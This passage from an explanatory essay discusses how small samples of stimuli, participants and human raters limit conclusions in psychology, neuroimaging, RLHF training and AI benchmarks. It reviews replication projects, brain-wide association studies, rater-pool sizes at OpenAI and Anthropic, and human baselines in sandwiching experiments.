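where ω is the standard deviation of the gain across questions. The number of people, J, does not appear in the middle term. If ω is 10 points and there are 20 questions, the standard error can't fall below about 2.2 points even with a million participants. For a true gain of five points, that caps power at about 61%. With 100 questions the floor drops to one point, and the cap almost disappears.

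*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reports this limit in brain imaging. It reanalyses several data sets with a model that treats the stimuli as a sample. The standardized effects were much smaller than in the usual analysis, despite fairly large numbers of participants, and the paper attributes this mainly to the small sets of stimuli. It notes that most researchers would distrust a comparison between five people in one condition and five in another, but routinely accept comparisons with as few stimuli per condition.

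Some recent AI studies do allow for both. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), which tested people using AI assistants that look up documents, included random effects for participants and for questions, because each person answered several questions and several people saw each question. Random intercepts for questions handle differences in difficulty, but here too the slope can matter more. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found that models with only random intercepts can make conclusions too optimistic, because a system may be reliable on some items and unreliable on others.

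Other parts of a study can be samples too. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a trial comparing two treatments for depression, whose results should hold for other therapists as well as other patients. Similarly, a judge's accuracy in a debate experiment depends on who is debating, so a few skilled or clumsy debaters can shift the result as much as a few unusual judges.

In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Tal Yarkoni extends the argument to nearly every feature of a study. Psychologists word their hypotheses to cover people, stimuli, tasks and research sites in general, but their statistical models usually allow only people to vary. He argues that the statistics therefore test a much narrower claim than the one in a study's title, which can greatly inflate false positives for the broader claim.

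This criticism fits alignment research quite well. Bowman and colleagues, for example, used only one chatbot and two sets of questions. Adding a random effect for chatbots would not help, because researchers can't estimate how much results vary between chatbots from a study of only one. They can repeat the study with different chatbots or limit the conclusion to the one they tested. A first study often has to fix most of its features to be feasible, but its confidence interval then accounts only for variation in the features it sampled.

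### When a fixed panel is enough

If a company employs ten reviewers and only wants to know whether a new interface makes those ten more accurate, it doesn't need to generalise to anyone else. Differences in how much the interface helps each reviewer then add no sampling error to the average, so the τ²/J term drops out. With 200 judgments per condition, the correct standard error is 1.4 points instead of 3.5. The questions may still be a sample, since the company presumably cares about future work as well as the test items.

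*Reliability of AI Agents* treats its raters as a fixed panel and estimates how severely each one scores, because the aim is to tell changes in the AI agent apart from changes in who did the scoring. This doesn't require knowing how other raters would have behaved, but it does require the raters to overlap. If one person scores all of March and another all of April, nobody can tell whether a rise in scores came from a better agent or a more lenient rater.

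A study can treat its judges as a fixed panel only if its conclusion is limited to those judges. Enough judgments from ten people can show that those ten did better with debate, but showing that debate helps people in general judge AI systems requires an estimate of how much people vary, and therefore more people.

A few participants could also support a general claim if the effect were nearly the same for everyone. If τ were 2 points instead of 10, the ten-person study would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, only slightly larger than for a fixed panel. Researchers in psychophysics can often defend the assumption that an effect varies little between people, because basic features of vision and hearing are similar among people with healthy senses. The assumption is harder to defend for a task like catching an AI system in a lie, where knowledge, patience and suspicion probably all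 matter. Similar responses from ten judges are only weak evidence for it, because ten people are too few to estimate τ precisely.

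## What did psychology and neuroimaging learn when small studies were repeated?

According to the calculations so far, a significant effect from a small study should usually shrink when researchers repeat the study, and it will often stop being significant. Psychologists have tested this prediction through replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), the best-known attempt, repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the replications found one. Effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

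Most of those replications each took place in a single laboratory, so a failure might have been due to that laboratory or its participants. The Many Labs projects ran the same experiments in many places. The first (2014) tested 13 effects, several of them already well established, on 6,344 people in 36 groups, and ten replicated consistently. Many Labs 2 (2018) tested 28 findings on more than 15,000 people, and 15 replicated. Effect size depended more on the finding than on where the experiment took place, so local differences can't explain most of the failures.

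A single small team can still get an unusual result. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, several teams repeated a small hearing experiment. The teams with the strongest and weakest results had 13 participants in total, and working alone they might have reached opposite conclusions about whether the original effect was real. Picking out the two extremes afterwards exaggerates the usual difference between teams, but readers of an ordinary small study see only one team's result and can't tell whether it is extreme.

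The newest large project is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Every claim was a positive result, and other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance. Counting each paper once, 49% replicated, meaning the new study found a significant effect with the same pattern. The figure for psychology alone was also 49%. In about 10% of papers, the new effect was significant but had the opposite pattern.

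The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation, r, was 0.10, down from 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, which typically fell from about 6% to about 1%.

### What a failed replication shows

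SCORE does not show how many of these failures came from small samples. The median original study had 206 participants, about ten times the number in many alignment studies, and Tyner and colleagues did not examine whether smaller original studies failed more often. They list small samples as one common explanation for failed replications, along with unpublished negative results, unreliable measures and research practices that make positive results more likely.

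Selective publication almost certainly played a part. In a subsample of 200 papers, the SCORE researchers collected every claim they could find, significant or not, and estimated that 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, we would expect only 80% to be significant.

Some of the failed replications may also have missed real effects. The replications had a median power of 99.6%, but that was the power to detect an effect as large as the original one, and Simonsohn warned against taking published effects at face value. If the true effect were a simple correlation of 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 people would have only about a 65% chance of detecting it. An effect that small might have little practical value, but it would still be real.

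The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original evidence again. The lowest came from requiring the original estimate to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, and exaggerated estimates often fall outside it even when the effect is real. "About half" fairly summarizes the significance results, but it doesn't measure how many published claims are true.

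### Brain scans and personal traits

Neuroscientists had reason to expect similar trouble. In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated the statistical power of 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They used each pooled result as the best guess at the true effect and calculated each study's chance of detecting it. The median was 21%. Their "optimistic" estimate for neuroscience as a whole was between about 8% and 31%, a range that *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* describes as "disastrously low".

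*Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the same 730 studies and found several distinct groups whose power varied widely around the median. Power was particularly low in studies linking individual genes to traits, and extremely low wherever the meta-analysis had found no effect. The second result is hard to blame on study design, because no sample is large enough to detect an effect that does not exist. The reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the 21% median to any particular neuroscience study, but power in the weakest subfields is still low.

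The clearest evidence on sample size comes from studies that ask whether people with a trait such as high cognitive ability have measurably different brains. Scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, and the median neuroimaging study has about 25 participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets totaling about 50,000 people to find out what a study that small could detect.

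The main analysis covered 3,928 children with high-quality scans. It correlated the thickness of the brain's outer layer, and the strength of connections between its regions, with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and demographics. Ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01 and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation to replicate in the other half of the sample was 0.16. Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2.

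When Marek and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 25 people from the large sample, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation was ±0.52. Two groups of 25 from the same population could therefore, by chance, show opposite relationships between the same brain measure and trait.

The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people. A study has 80% power when the true correlation, r, is 2.8 standard errors, so it needs roughly (2.8/r)² people. The table uses a slightly more exact version of this formula for Marek and colleagues' correlations and assumes that researchers test only one brain measure at the usual significance threshold.

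| True correlation | Where it stands in the data | People needed for 80% power | Power with 25 people | Significant results in the wrong direction (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Median | about 78,000 | 5% | 45% |
| 0.06 | Start of the top 1% | about 2,200 | 6% | 21% |
| 0.16 | Largest that replicated | about 300 | 12% | 3% |

With 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant. Any significant correlation in a study that small was therefore at least two and a half times as large as the strongest one that Marek and colleagues could replicate. Even with several hundred people, few associations replicated. When two samples of equal size each had fewer than 500 people, about 5% of associations were significant in both. With 1,964 people in each, 25% were.

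Marek and colleagues limited their conclusion to differences between people. They found that 25 people are enough to map how the brain is typically organised, because averaging across them removes much of the individual variation. Repeated scans of one person can produce a reliable map of that person's brain. Small studies have also established many links between brain and behaviour by comparing people before and after a treatment, or by giving them a task that strongly activates part of the brain.

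### The argument over thousands

Marek and colleagues' conclusion that such studies need thousands of people drew objections, some of them about methods that combine many brain measures into one prediction. In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) agreed that correlating one brain measure at a time requires large samples, but argued that the combined methods can work with far fewer people.

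Spisak and colleagues first objected that Marek's team had tested these models on the same people it had used to build them. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it, so this kind of test overstates its accuracy. Cross-validation, the usual remedy, repeatedly builds the model on part of the sample and tests it on the rest. Using cross-validation and a different prediction method, Spisak and colleagues got replicable results for five of six traits with samples of 75 to 500 people. They also warned that demanding unnecessarily large samples could discourage researchers from trying new tasks or studying rare conditions.

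In a reply, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the six traits were age and five closely related cognitive measures, and that the data came from young adults scanned on one machine. They ran the same code on 64 combinations of brain measure and trait in a larger and more diverse sample of children. When they used 1,000 people to build the model, 31% of the combinations replicated. With 500 people, 14% did, and with 75, none did.

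The reply also gives a reason not to rely on cross-validation alone. In a competition to identify autism from brain scans, researchers' cross-validated results kept improving as they worked with the data longer, but the models with the best results did worse on data the organisers held back. Researchers who repeatedly adjust a model after seeing its test results are partly fitting it to the test data.

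Neither side thinks one sample size suits every study. Spisak and colleagues showed that a few hundred people are sometimes enough, but they had chosen traits with relatively large effects. The reply showed that a few hundred were not enough for most of the relationships researchers might want to study.

In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,695 scans from 63 datasets to find ways to make effects larger relative to the variation around them. One method was to recruit more people from the extremes, such as mostly younger and older adults in a study of how brain volume changes with age. In one dataset, this cut the sample needed for 80% replicability from about 200 people to fewer than 100.

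Scanning each person twice also helped in some cases. In another dataset, a second scan increased the standardized effect of age by 156%, and further scans added little. But repeated measurement made many links between brain structure and behaviour look weaker. A child may score worse on a vocabulary test after a bad night's sleep even though the child's brain volume has not changed. The usual statistical models treat the relationship within a person as the same as the relationship between people. When one is strong and the other weak, the models average them unless the researchers estimate the two separately.

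Another criticism is that Marek and colleagues may have been too optimistic about statistical power. They had treated a large dataset as the whole population and drawn smaller samples from it. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, tried this procedure on 1,000 simulated people whose brain measures had no relationship to their behaviour. The method should have estimated power at 5%, the false-positive rate, but at the full sample size it estimated 63%.

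This happens because the original sample already contains chance correlations. Suppose two unrelated measures happen to correlate at 0.11 in the 1,000 people. New samples drawn from those same people will vary around 0.11 instead of zero, so the chance correlation appears to replicate. Burns and colleagues found that the bias largely disappears when each new sample is no more than a tenth the size of the original. They concluded that studies testing one brain measure after another need tens of thousands of people.

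Part of their evidence was that Marek and colleagues had estimated 68% power with 3,928 people from one dataset but only about 1% with 4,000 people from a larger one. The two estimates are not fully comparable, because the larger dataset could identify many weaker associations, which are harder to find again in a sample of 4,000. Still, the simulation is convincing, and the dispute has left little support for the original practice of looking for such relationships in 25 people.

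### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis appeared to show brain activity that matched the task. This well-known study is often used to argue against small samples, but it concerns a different problem.

A brain scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. In a scan with 50,000 voxels and no real activity, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 2,500 false positives, and a threshold of 0.001 would still produce about 50. Researchers who don't correct for multiple comparisons can therefore nearly always find some "active" voxels. Bennett's team had deliberately left out this correction, and the activity disappeared when they applied it.

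Scanning more dead salmon would not have reduced the expected number of false positives, because a test's false positive rate depends on its threshold, not on the sample size. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50,000 voxels, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000001.

Correcting for multiple tests sets a stricter threshold for significance, which reduces a study's power. Marek and colleagues calculated that detecting the strongest 1% of brain–trait correlations with 80% power took about 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it. A team that plans to test many outcomes therefore needs both the correction and more participants.

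The same thing can happen in a study of people using AI, with far fewer tests. If researchers compare two groups on accuracy, speed, confidence and 17 other independent outcomes, and the AI system affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is the same with 20 participants or 2,000.

### Seventy answers from one dataset

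Replication projects test whether new data give the same answer, while *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) tested whether different analysts reach the same answer from the same data. Seventy research teams received the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with its usual methods. One hypothesis was that activity in a certain region increased with the size of a possible gain.

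No two teams analysed the data identically. For one hypothesis, 84% reported a significant result, and for three others, only about 6% did. The teams disagreed more about the remaining five, where between 21% and 37% reported a significant result. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% if they had split evenly. For every hypothesis, at least four teams used methods that gave a significant result.

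The teams' underlying results were more alike than their answers. Before applying a significance threshold, most teams had fairly similar maps of brain activity, and combining the maps showed significant agreement about which areas were active. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that hiding everything below a threshold makes such studies look less reproducible than they are. If a region is just above the threshold in one analysis and just below it in another, the analyses appear to disagree even if their estimates are almost the same.

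The results still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied a single threshold and a single definition of each region to all the teams' maps. Seven teams produced maps that ran opposite to most of the others for two hypotheses, and at least four of those teams had made the mistake of not separating the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task.

Analysing brain images involves an unusually long series of choices, but analysts can disagree about simpler data too. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* had 71 teams analyse one social-science dataset. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and most of the rest were not significant. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences. Analysts agreed more in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality,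 analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which used another method of measuring brain activity. At least 80% of its 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about the participants as a group.

A confidence interval usually leaves out this uncertainty because it is calculated for one fixed analysis. Pre-registration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, stops researchers from choosing a method because they like its result. Other methods may still be reasonable, so Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend analysing complex data in several ways and publishing all the results.

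### From brains to neural networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) applies some of these ideas to AI. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model produces its outputs, often by looking for patterns in the numbers it computes along the way. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods also find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have not learned anything.

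They demonstrated the problem with an untrained language model. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested many of its internal measurements for correlation with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant, and a simple classifier could predict the answer from the model's internal numbers better than chance. Even a random network passes along some information about the words it receives, so the classifier's success does not show that the network had learned what a positive review is.

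They propose running the same analysis on several randomized copies of the network and checking whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. They consider this a minimum standard because, even with perfect statistics, several incompatible explanations may fit a network's behaviour equally well, and collecting more of the same data will not show which is right.

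Méloux and colleagues explicitly exclude studies of whether people find explanations useful, which aim to learn what people understand. That leaves out most experiments on human oversight, where their main remedy is difficult to copy. Randomizing a network's weights and testing it again under identical conditions takes almost no effort. The nearest equivalent in an experiment on people is a control condition, perhaps with explanations that carry no useful information, which requires more participants or more of each participant's time.

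### What carries over to people using AI

Neuroimaging's figure of thousands of participants should not become a general rule for experiments on people using AI, because it comes from searches through tens of thousands of weak correlations across people. A debate experiment typically measures whether a method changes people's average accuracy, and researchers can test each person with and without the method. Burns and colleagues quote an estimate that, with the same number of participants, correlations across people can have as little as 5–10% of the statistical power of within-person comparisons.

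The ten-person study from the previous section had about 73% power to detect an average gain of ten percentage points, but it would have only about 8% power to detect whether people with more chatbot experience gain more, if the true correlation is 0.2. Reaching 80% power for that correlation would take about 190 people.

Many alignment questions are about differences between people, such as which raters are easiest to flatter, whether confident judges are more accurate, or whether expertise protects people from misleading advice. With 19 people, the number in Michael and colleagues' debate study, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. With the 153 people in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, it must reach about 0.16. A small study may therefore give a useful answer about an average effect but almost no information about who benefits most, even though the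 same paper reports both results.

Kang and colleagues' advice about recruitment applies here too. A team interested in expertise could recruit complete novices and experienced specialists instead of whoever is available. This makes a real relationship easier to detect, but the correlation will be larger than it would be in a typical group of users, so the team should not report it as the correlation for typical users.

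Testing people under both conditions does not guarantee a large effect. Most findings in the Many Labs projects came from experiments that changed what participants saw or did, and many still failed to replicate. Spisak and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which researchers used only 20 people to build a model that recognises a person's state from brain scans. The model later worked well in more than 600 people from 20 independent studies. Its effect was very large, at more than two standard deviations. A method that helps people oversee AI might have an effect that large, but researchers would need evidence of this before relying on a sample of 20.

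Studies are harder to replicate when they involve a changing technology. Tyner and colleagues discuss how to repeat an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as an example. Researchers could use Obama again or choose the current president, depending on whether the original claim was about Obama or about presidents. Anyone repeating Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment has to make a similar choice between the original chatbot and a newer one. If a newer chatbot gives a different result, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the newer system may affect people differently. Researchers who can still run the old chatbot could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning new participants to one of the two systems.

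## What does a small pool of raters put into models and benchmark scores?

If a company trains a model on the ratings of twenty unusual people, their tastes become part of the product. To find out how much those tastes matter, the company would have to train a second model on other people's ratings. A psychologist who recruits twenty unusual people may publish a wrong estimate, but other researchers can correct it by repeating the study.

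### How a choice becomes a training signal

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A rater read a prompt and ranked between four and nine answers to it. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, r, by minimising

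−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This makes the gap between two scores match the log odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, the scores are about ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 apart. The scores depend only on the prompt and the answer, so the gap is the same whether every rater chooses A 60% of the time or twelve of twenty raters always choose A and the other eight always choose B.

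OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. When there are only two possible answers, this training multiplies the model's original odds of giving A by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the model started at 50–50 and β is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), a modest majority among the raters leads the model to give A 98% of the time.

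Suppose the public is evenly divided between people who always prefer a cautious answer and people who always prefer a blunt one. About half of all pools of twenty raters would split 12 to 8 or more unevenly. With a 12 to 8 split, the model gives the majority's preferred answer 98% of the time, whether that is the cautious or the blunt one. More comparisons from the same twenty people would only measure the pool's 60% majority more precisely.

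### The early pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate InstructGPT's answers. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with it, and they selected people partly for agreeing with the researchers. The "soft" cut-off was 75% agreement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so those labels can't show where contractors would have disagreed.

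Anthropic's early data came from an even narrower group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports datasets totaling about 162,000 comparisons. When the researchers reviewed their workers, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. If each person supplies a share w of a dataset, the average taste in it varies by chance about as much as that of 1/Σw² people who contribute equally. Twenty people with 4% each give 1/(20 × 0.04²), or about 31. This is an upper limit, because unequal shares among the twenty would lower it, as would including the other workers' shares. If the 80% held throughout the project, the 162,000 comparisons captured average taste no more reliably than about 31 people contributing equally would (calculated from the published figures).

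Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's figure was higher, at 73%, but it measured how often workers agreed with each other rather than with researchers.

More comparisons help with careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' choices.

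There is also some evidence that raters' individual quirks mattered less than the cautious-or-blunt example suggests. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the excluded group. Raters who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But InstructGPT won about 85% of direct comparisons with GPT-3, so moderate differences in taste could hardly have changed the winner.

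These tests can't detect a taste that the whole pool shares. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. A much larger pool with the same instructions might have produced the same habit. Anthropic's workers, who were not expected to check facts thoroughly, often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

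### What companies disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the detail came from 2022 and 2023, when the projects that described their raters used 30 to 40 people. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not say how many people made them. Chalkidis found no further information about who the raters were for GPT-4 and its successors. According to the documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic uses several companies to hire and manage raters, but the documents give no numbers.

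Companies have become more secretive in other ways too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, although the index had also changed its criteria and added companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The current pools may well be much larger than the early ones. Human ratings may also matter less directly, since Meta and Alibaba now say that models generate most of their training data. The early raters' preferences could still influence later models, though, if a model trained on their choices helps to write or select the data for its successor.

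### Mistakes or different values?

You can't tell from a 73% agreement rate alone whether raters make mistakes or want different things. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, for example, two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. A single rater also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

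Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and everyone, including the researchers, independently finds it 83% of the time. Two people then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). A majority of three is right 92% of the time and agrees with a researcher 78% of the time, close to the real figure. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but in every comparison 83% of people prefer one summary and 17% the other. The agreement rates are the same, but a majority vote now removes a minority's opinion instead of errors.

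Asking the same person again can help separate careless answers from settled opinions, because careless answers are more likely to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated questions in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases where someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these cases the person probably had no real preference.

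They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two wordings of the same prompt, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

That reversal is hard to interpret, because the more consistent half of raters also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. A person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency may therefore select strict raters as well as careful ones, which would replace one set of values with another. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves the trained model.

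Some disagreement between raters comes from what they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed about 62% of the time when they chose the better answer overall. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Two raters may agree that one answer is more helpful and the other safer but disagree about which matters more, and their overall choices alone don't show this.

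Datasets with many raters per item can show whether people differ in consistent ways. In DICES, 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled these ratings to test how well the ratings could distinguish a good model from a deliberately worsened copy. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. Keeping the same raters should have made little difference if disagreement were just random error.

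Even when raters differ consistently, they may not differ in values. One rater may take "safe" to mean polite, while another takes it to mean free of dangerous information. Both would pass a consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters or analysing their answers across groups to find out how they understand the question.

### More items or more raters?

Disagreement among raters also affects benchmarks that score a model by comparing its answers with people's, for example on whether a comment is toxic. Researchers usually collect one to five ratings per item. With the same budget, they could instead use fewer items and have more people rate each one.

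*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google, compared these options in a simulation. For each item, the program draws a division of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", from a pattern fitted to real ratings. It then draws a number of human ratings from that division, and the same number of answers from each of two models. Model A's answers come from the same division, so it represents people perfectly. Model B's come from a version mixed with random noise, so it is worse by design. The program scores both models against the human ratings, repeats the process 1,000 times, and compares the results with runs in which it has shuffled the two models' answers together. A design is good if this comparison can detect that A is better.

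The best design depended on how the researchers scored the models. To measure accuracy, they checked whether a model's most common answer to each item matched the most common human answer. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, model A beat model B in 86% of runs when one person rated each of 2,500 items, but in only 23% when 250 people rated each of ten items. With that many answers per item, a little noise rarely changes which answer is most common, so both models usually match the most common human answer. Ten items also give the models few chances to differ.

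Researchers can instead measure how closely a model matches the spread of opinion. Suppose 18 of 30 people call a chatbot's reply acceptable and 12 call it harmful. Model A predicts that 60% of people would accept the reply, and Model B predicts 95%. If a team asks only three of the 30, and all three happen to accept the reply, it will wrongly rank Model B above Model A.

| Raters | Share who accept the reply | Model A's error | Model B's error | Better model |
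|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 100% | 40 points | 5 points | B |
| Thirty | 60% | 0 points | 35 points | A |

About one in five possible groups of three would produce this reversal. A majority vote would not distinguish the models, because both correctly predict that most people would accept the reply.

In the simulation based on DICES, it took at least 1,000 ratings to reliably separate the models on accuracy, and one rater per conversation worked best. To separate them on the spread of opinion, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 raters per conversation. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that researchers often need more than ten raters per item, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers balance the number of items well against the number of raters per item.

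This advice applies mainly to measures of spread, and even for those it does not always help. In the simulation with 2,500 ratings, the measure of spread favoured A in 86% of runs with one rater per item, about 77% with five to 25, and 87% with 250, so the usual handful of raters did worse than a single rater. More items are not always better for accuracy either. For a dataset with twelve possible answers, the best design had 100 raters per item, presumably because a few raters choosing among twelve options often produce the wrong majority.

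A bigger concern is that 500 ratings cover only about six conversations if 80 people rate each one. Six may be enough to detect the noise in the simulation, which adds the same proportion to B's answers on every item. But a real model may be better at discussing medicine and worse at politics, and six conversations can't represent both subjects well. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

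*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) makes the opposite recommendation, to spend a fixed budget on rating more items. It found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But two ratings per document are far too few to measure a spread of opinion, so the studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest.

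The 2025 simulation also treats each rating as if it came from a new person. The follow-up that used DICES corrected this for the toxicity data too, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. This correction raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500, so 1,000 ratings may not be enough for a team that has a few people do all the rating.

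### When raters use language models

These calculations assume that raters do their own rating. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used a language model when paid to summarise a text. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer workers may use a model for rating.

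Suppose that 16 of 40 raters paste every question into the same chatbot and submit its choice. The chatbot has 40% of the votes, and the other 24 people have 2.5% each. The earlier formula makes this pool equivalent to 1/(0.4² + 24 × 0.025²), or about six independent raters. Recruiting 400 people would barely help if the same share used the chatbot, because the effective number can never exceed 1/0.4², or 6.25. The loss would be smaller if people used different chatbots or sometimes overruled them. The chatbot's choices would also bias the average, because the chatbot is not a random member of the public.

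The usual quality checks might make such a pool look better. If two raters normally agree 72% of the time, and the 16 chatbot users always agree with each other, the pool's agreement rises to about 76%. A chatbot that gives the same answer each time would also pass a consistency test that many honest people fail. A company that deliberately replaces raters with a model at least knows which ratings came from people.

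## When does "better than humans" rest on too few humans?

A human baseline is an estimate, often from a handful of people, and it depends on much more than their skill. Researchers decide whom to recruit, what to pay them, how much time, practice and help from tools to allow, which attempts to drop, and how to combine the rest into one number. If a company reports that its model beats experts at chemistry questions, readers will probably take the experts' score as a fact about experts rather than an estimate that depends on these choices.

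A time limit alone can determine whether a chatbot scores higher than humans. QuALITY is a reading test with stories of about 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes, and the average score without help was 48.6%. The published estimate for people without a time limit is 93.5%. The chatbot's best score was 66.9%, about 18 points above the participants' average and 27 points below the estimate for people without a time limit. Testing a thousand people with the same five-minute limit would have measured that average more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown how well people do when they have time to read the story.

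### Removing the people who beat the model

The time limit was meant to make the task hard enough for a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. This imitates scalable oversight, except that somebody can still check the answers. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts and letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it.

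The study had two groups of five people, one answering MMLU's exam questions and the other answering questions about the QuALITY stories. Everyone did 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it, and without web search. In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four. That person scored 84% on MMLU, where the others averaged 57%, and 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Both of these people also beat the model's best result, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

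The researchers reasoned that sandwiching needs people who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply, and that these two apparently did not lack any. They could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two led them to suspect unusual talents for trivia and speed-reading.

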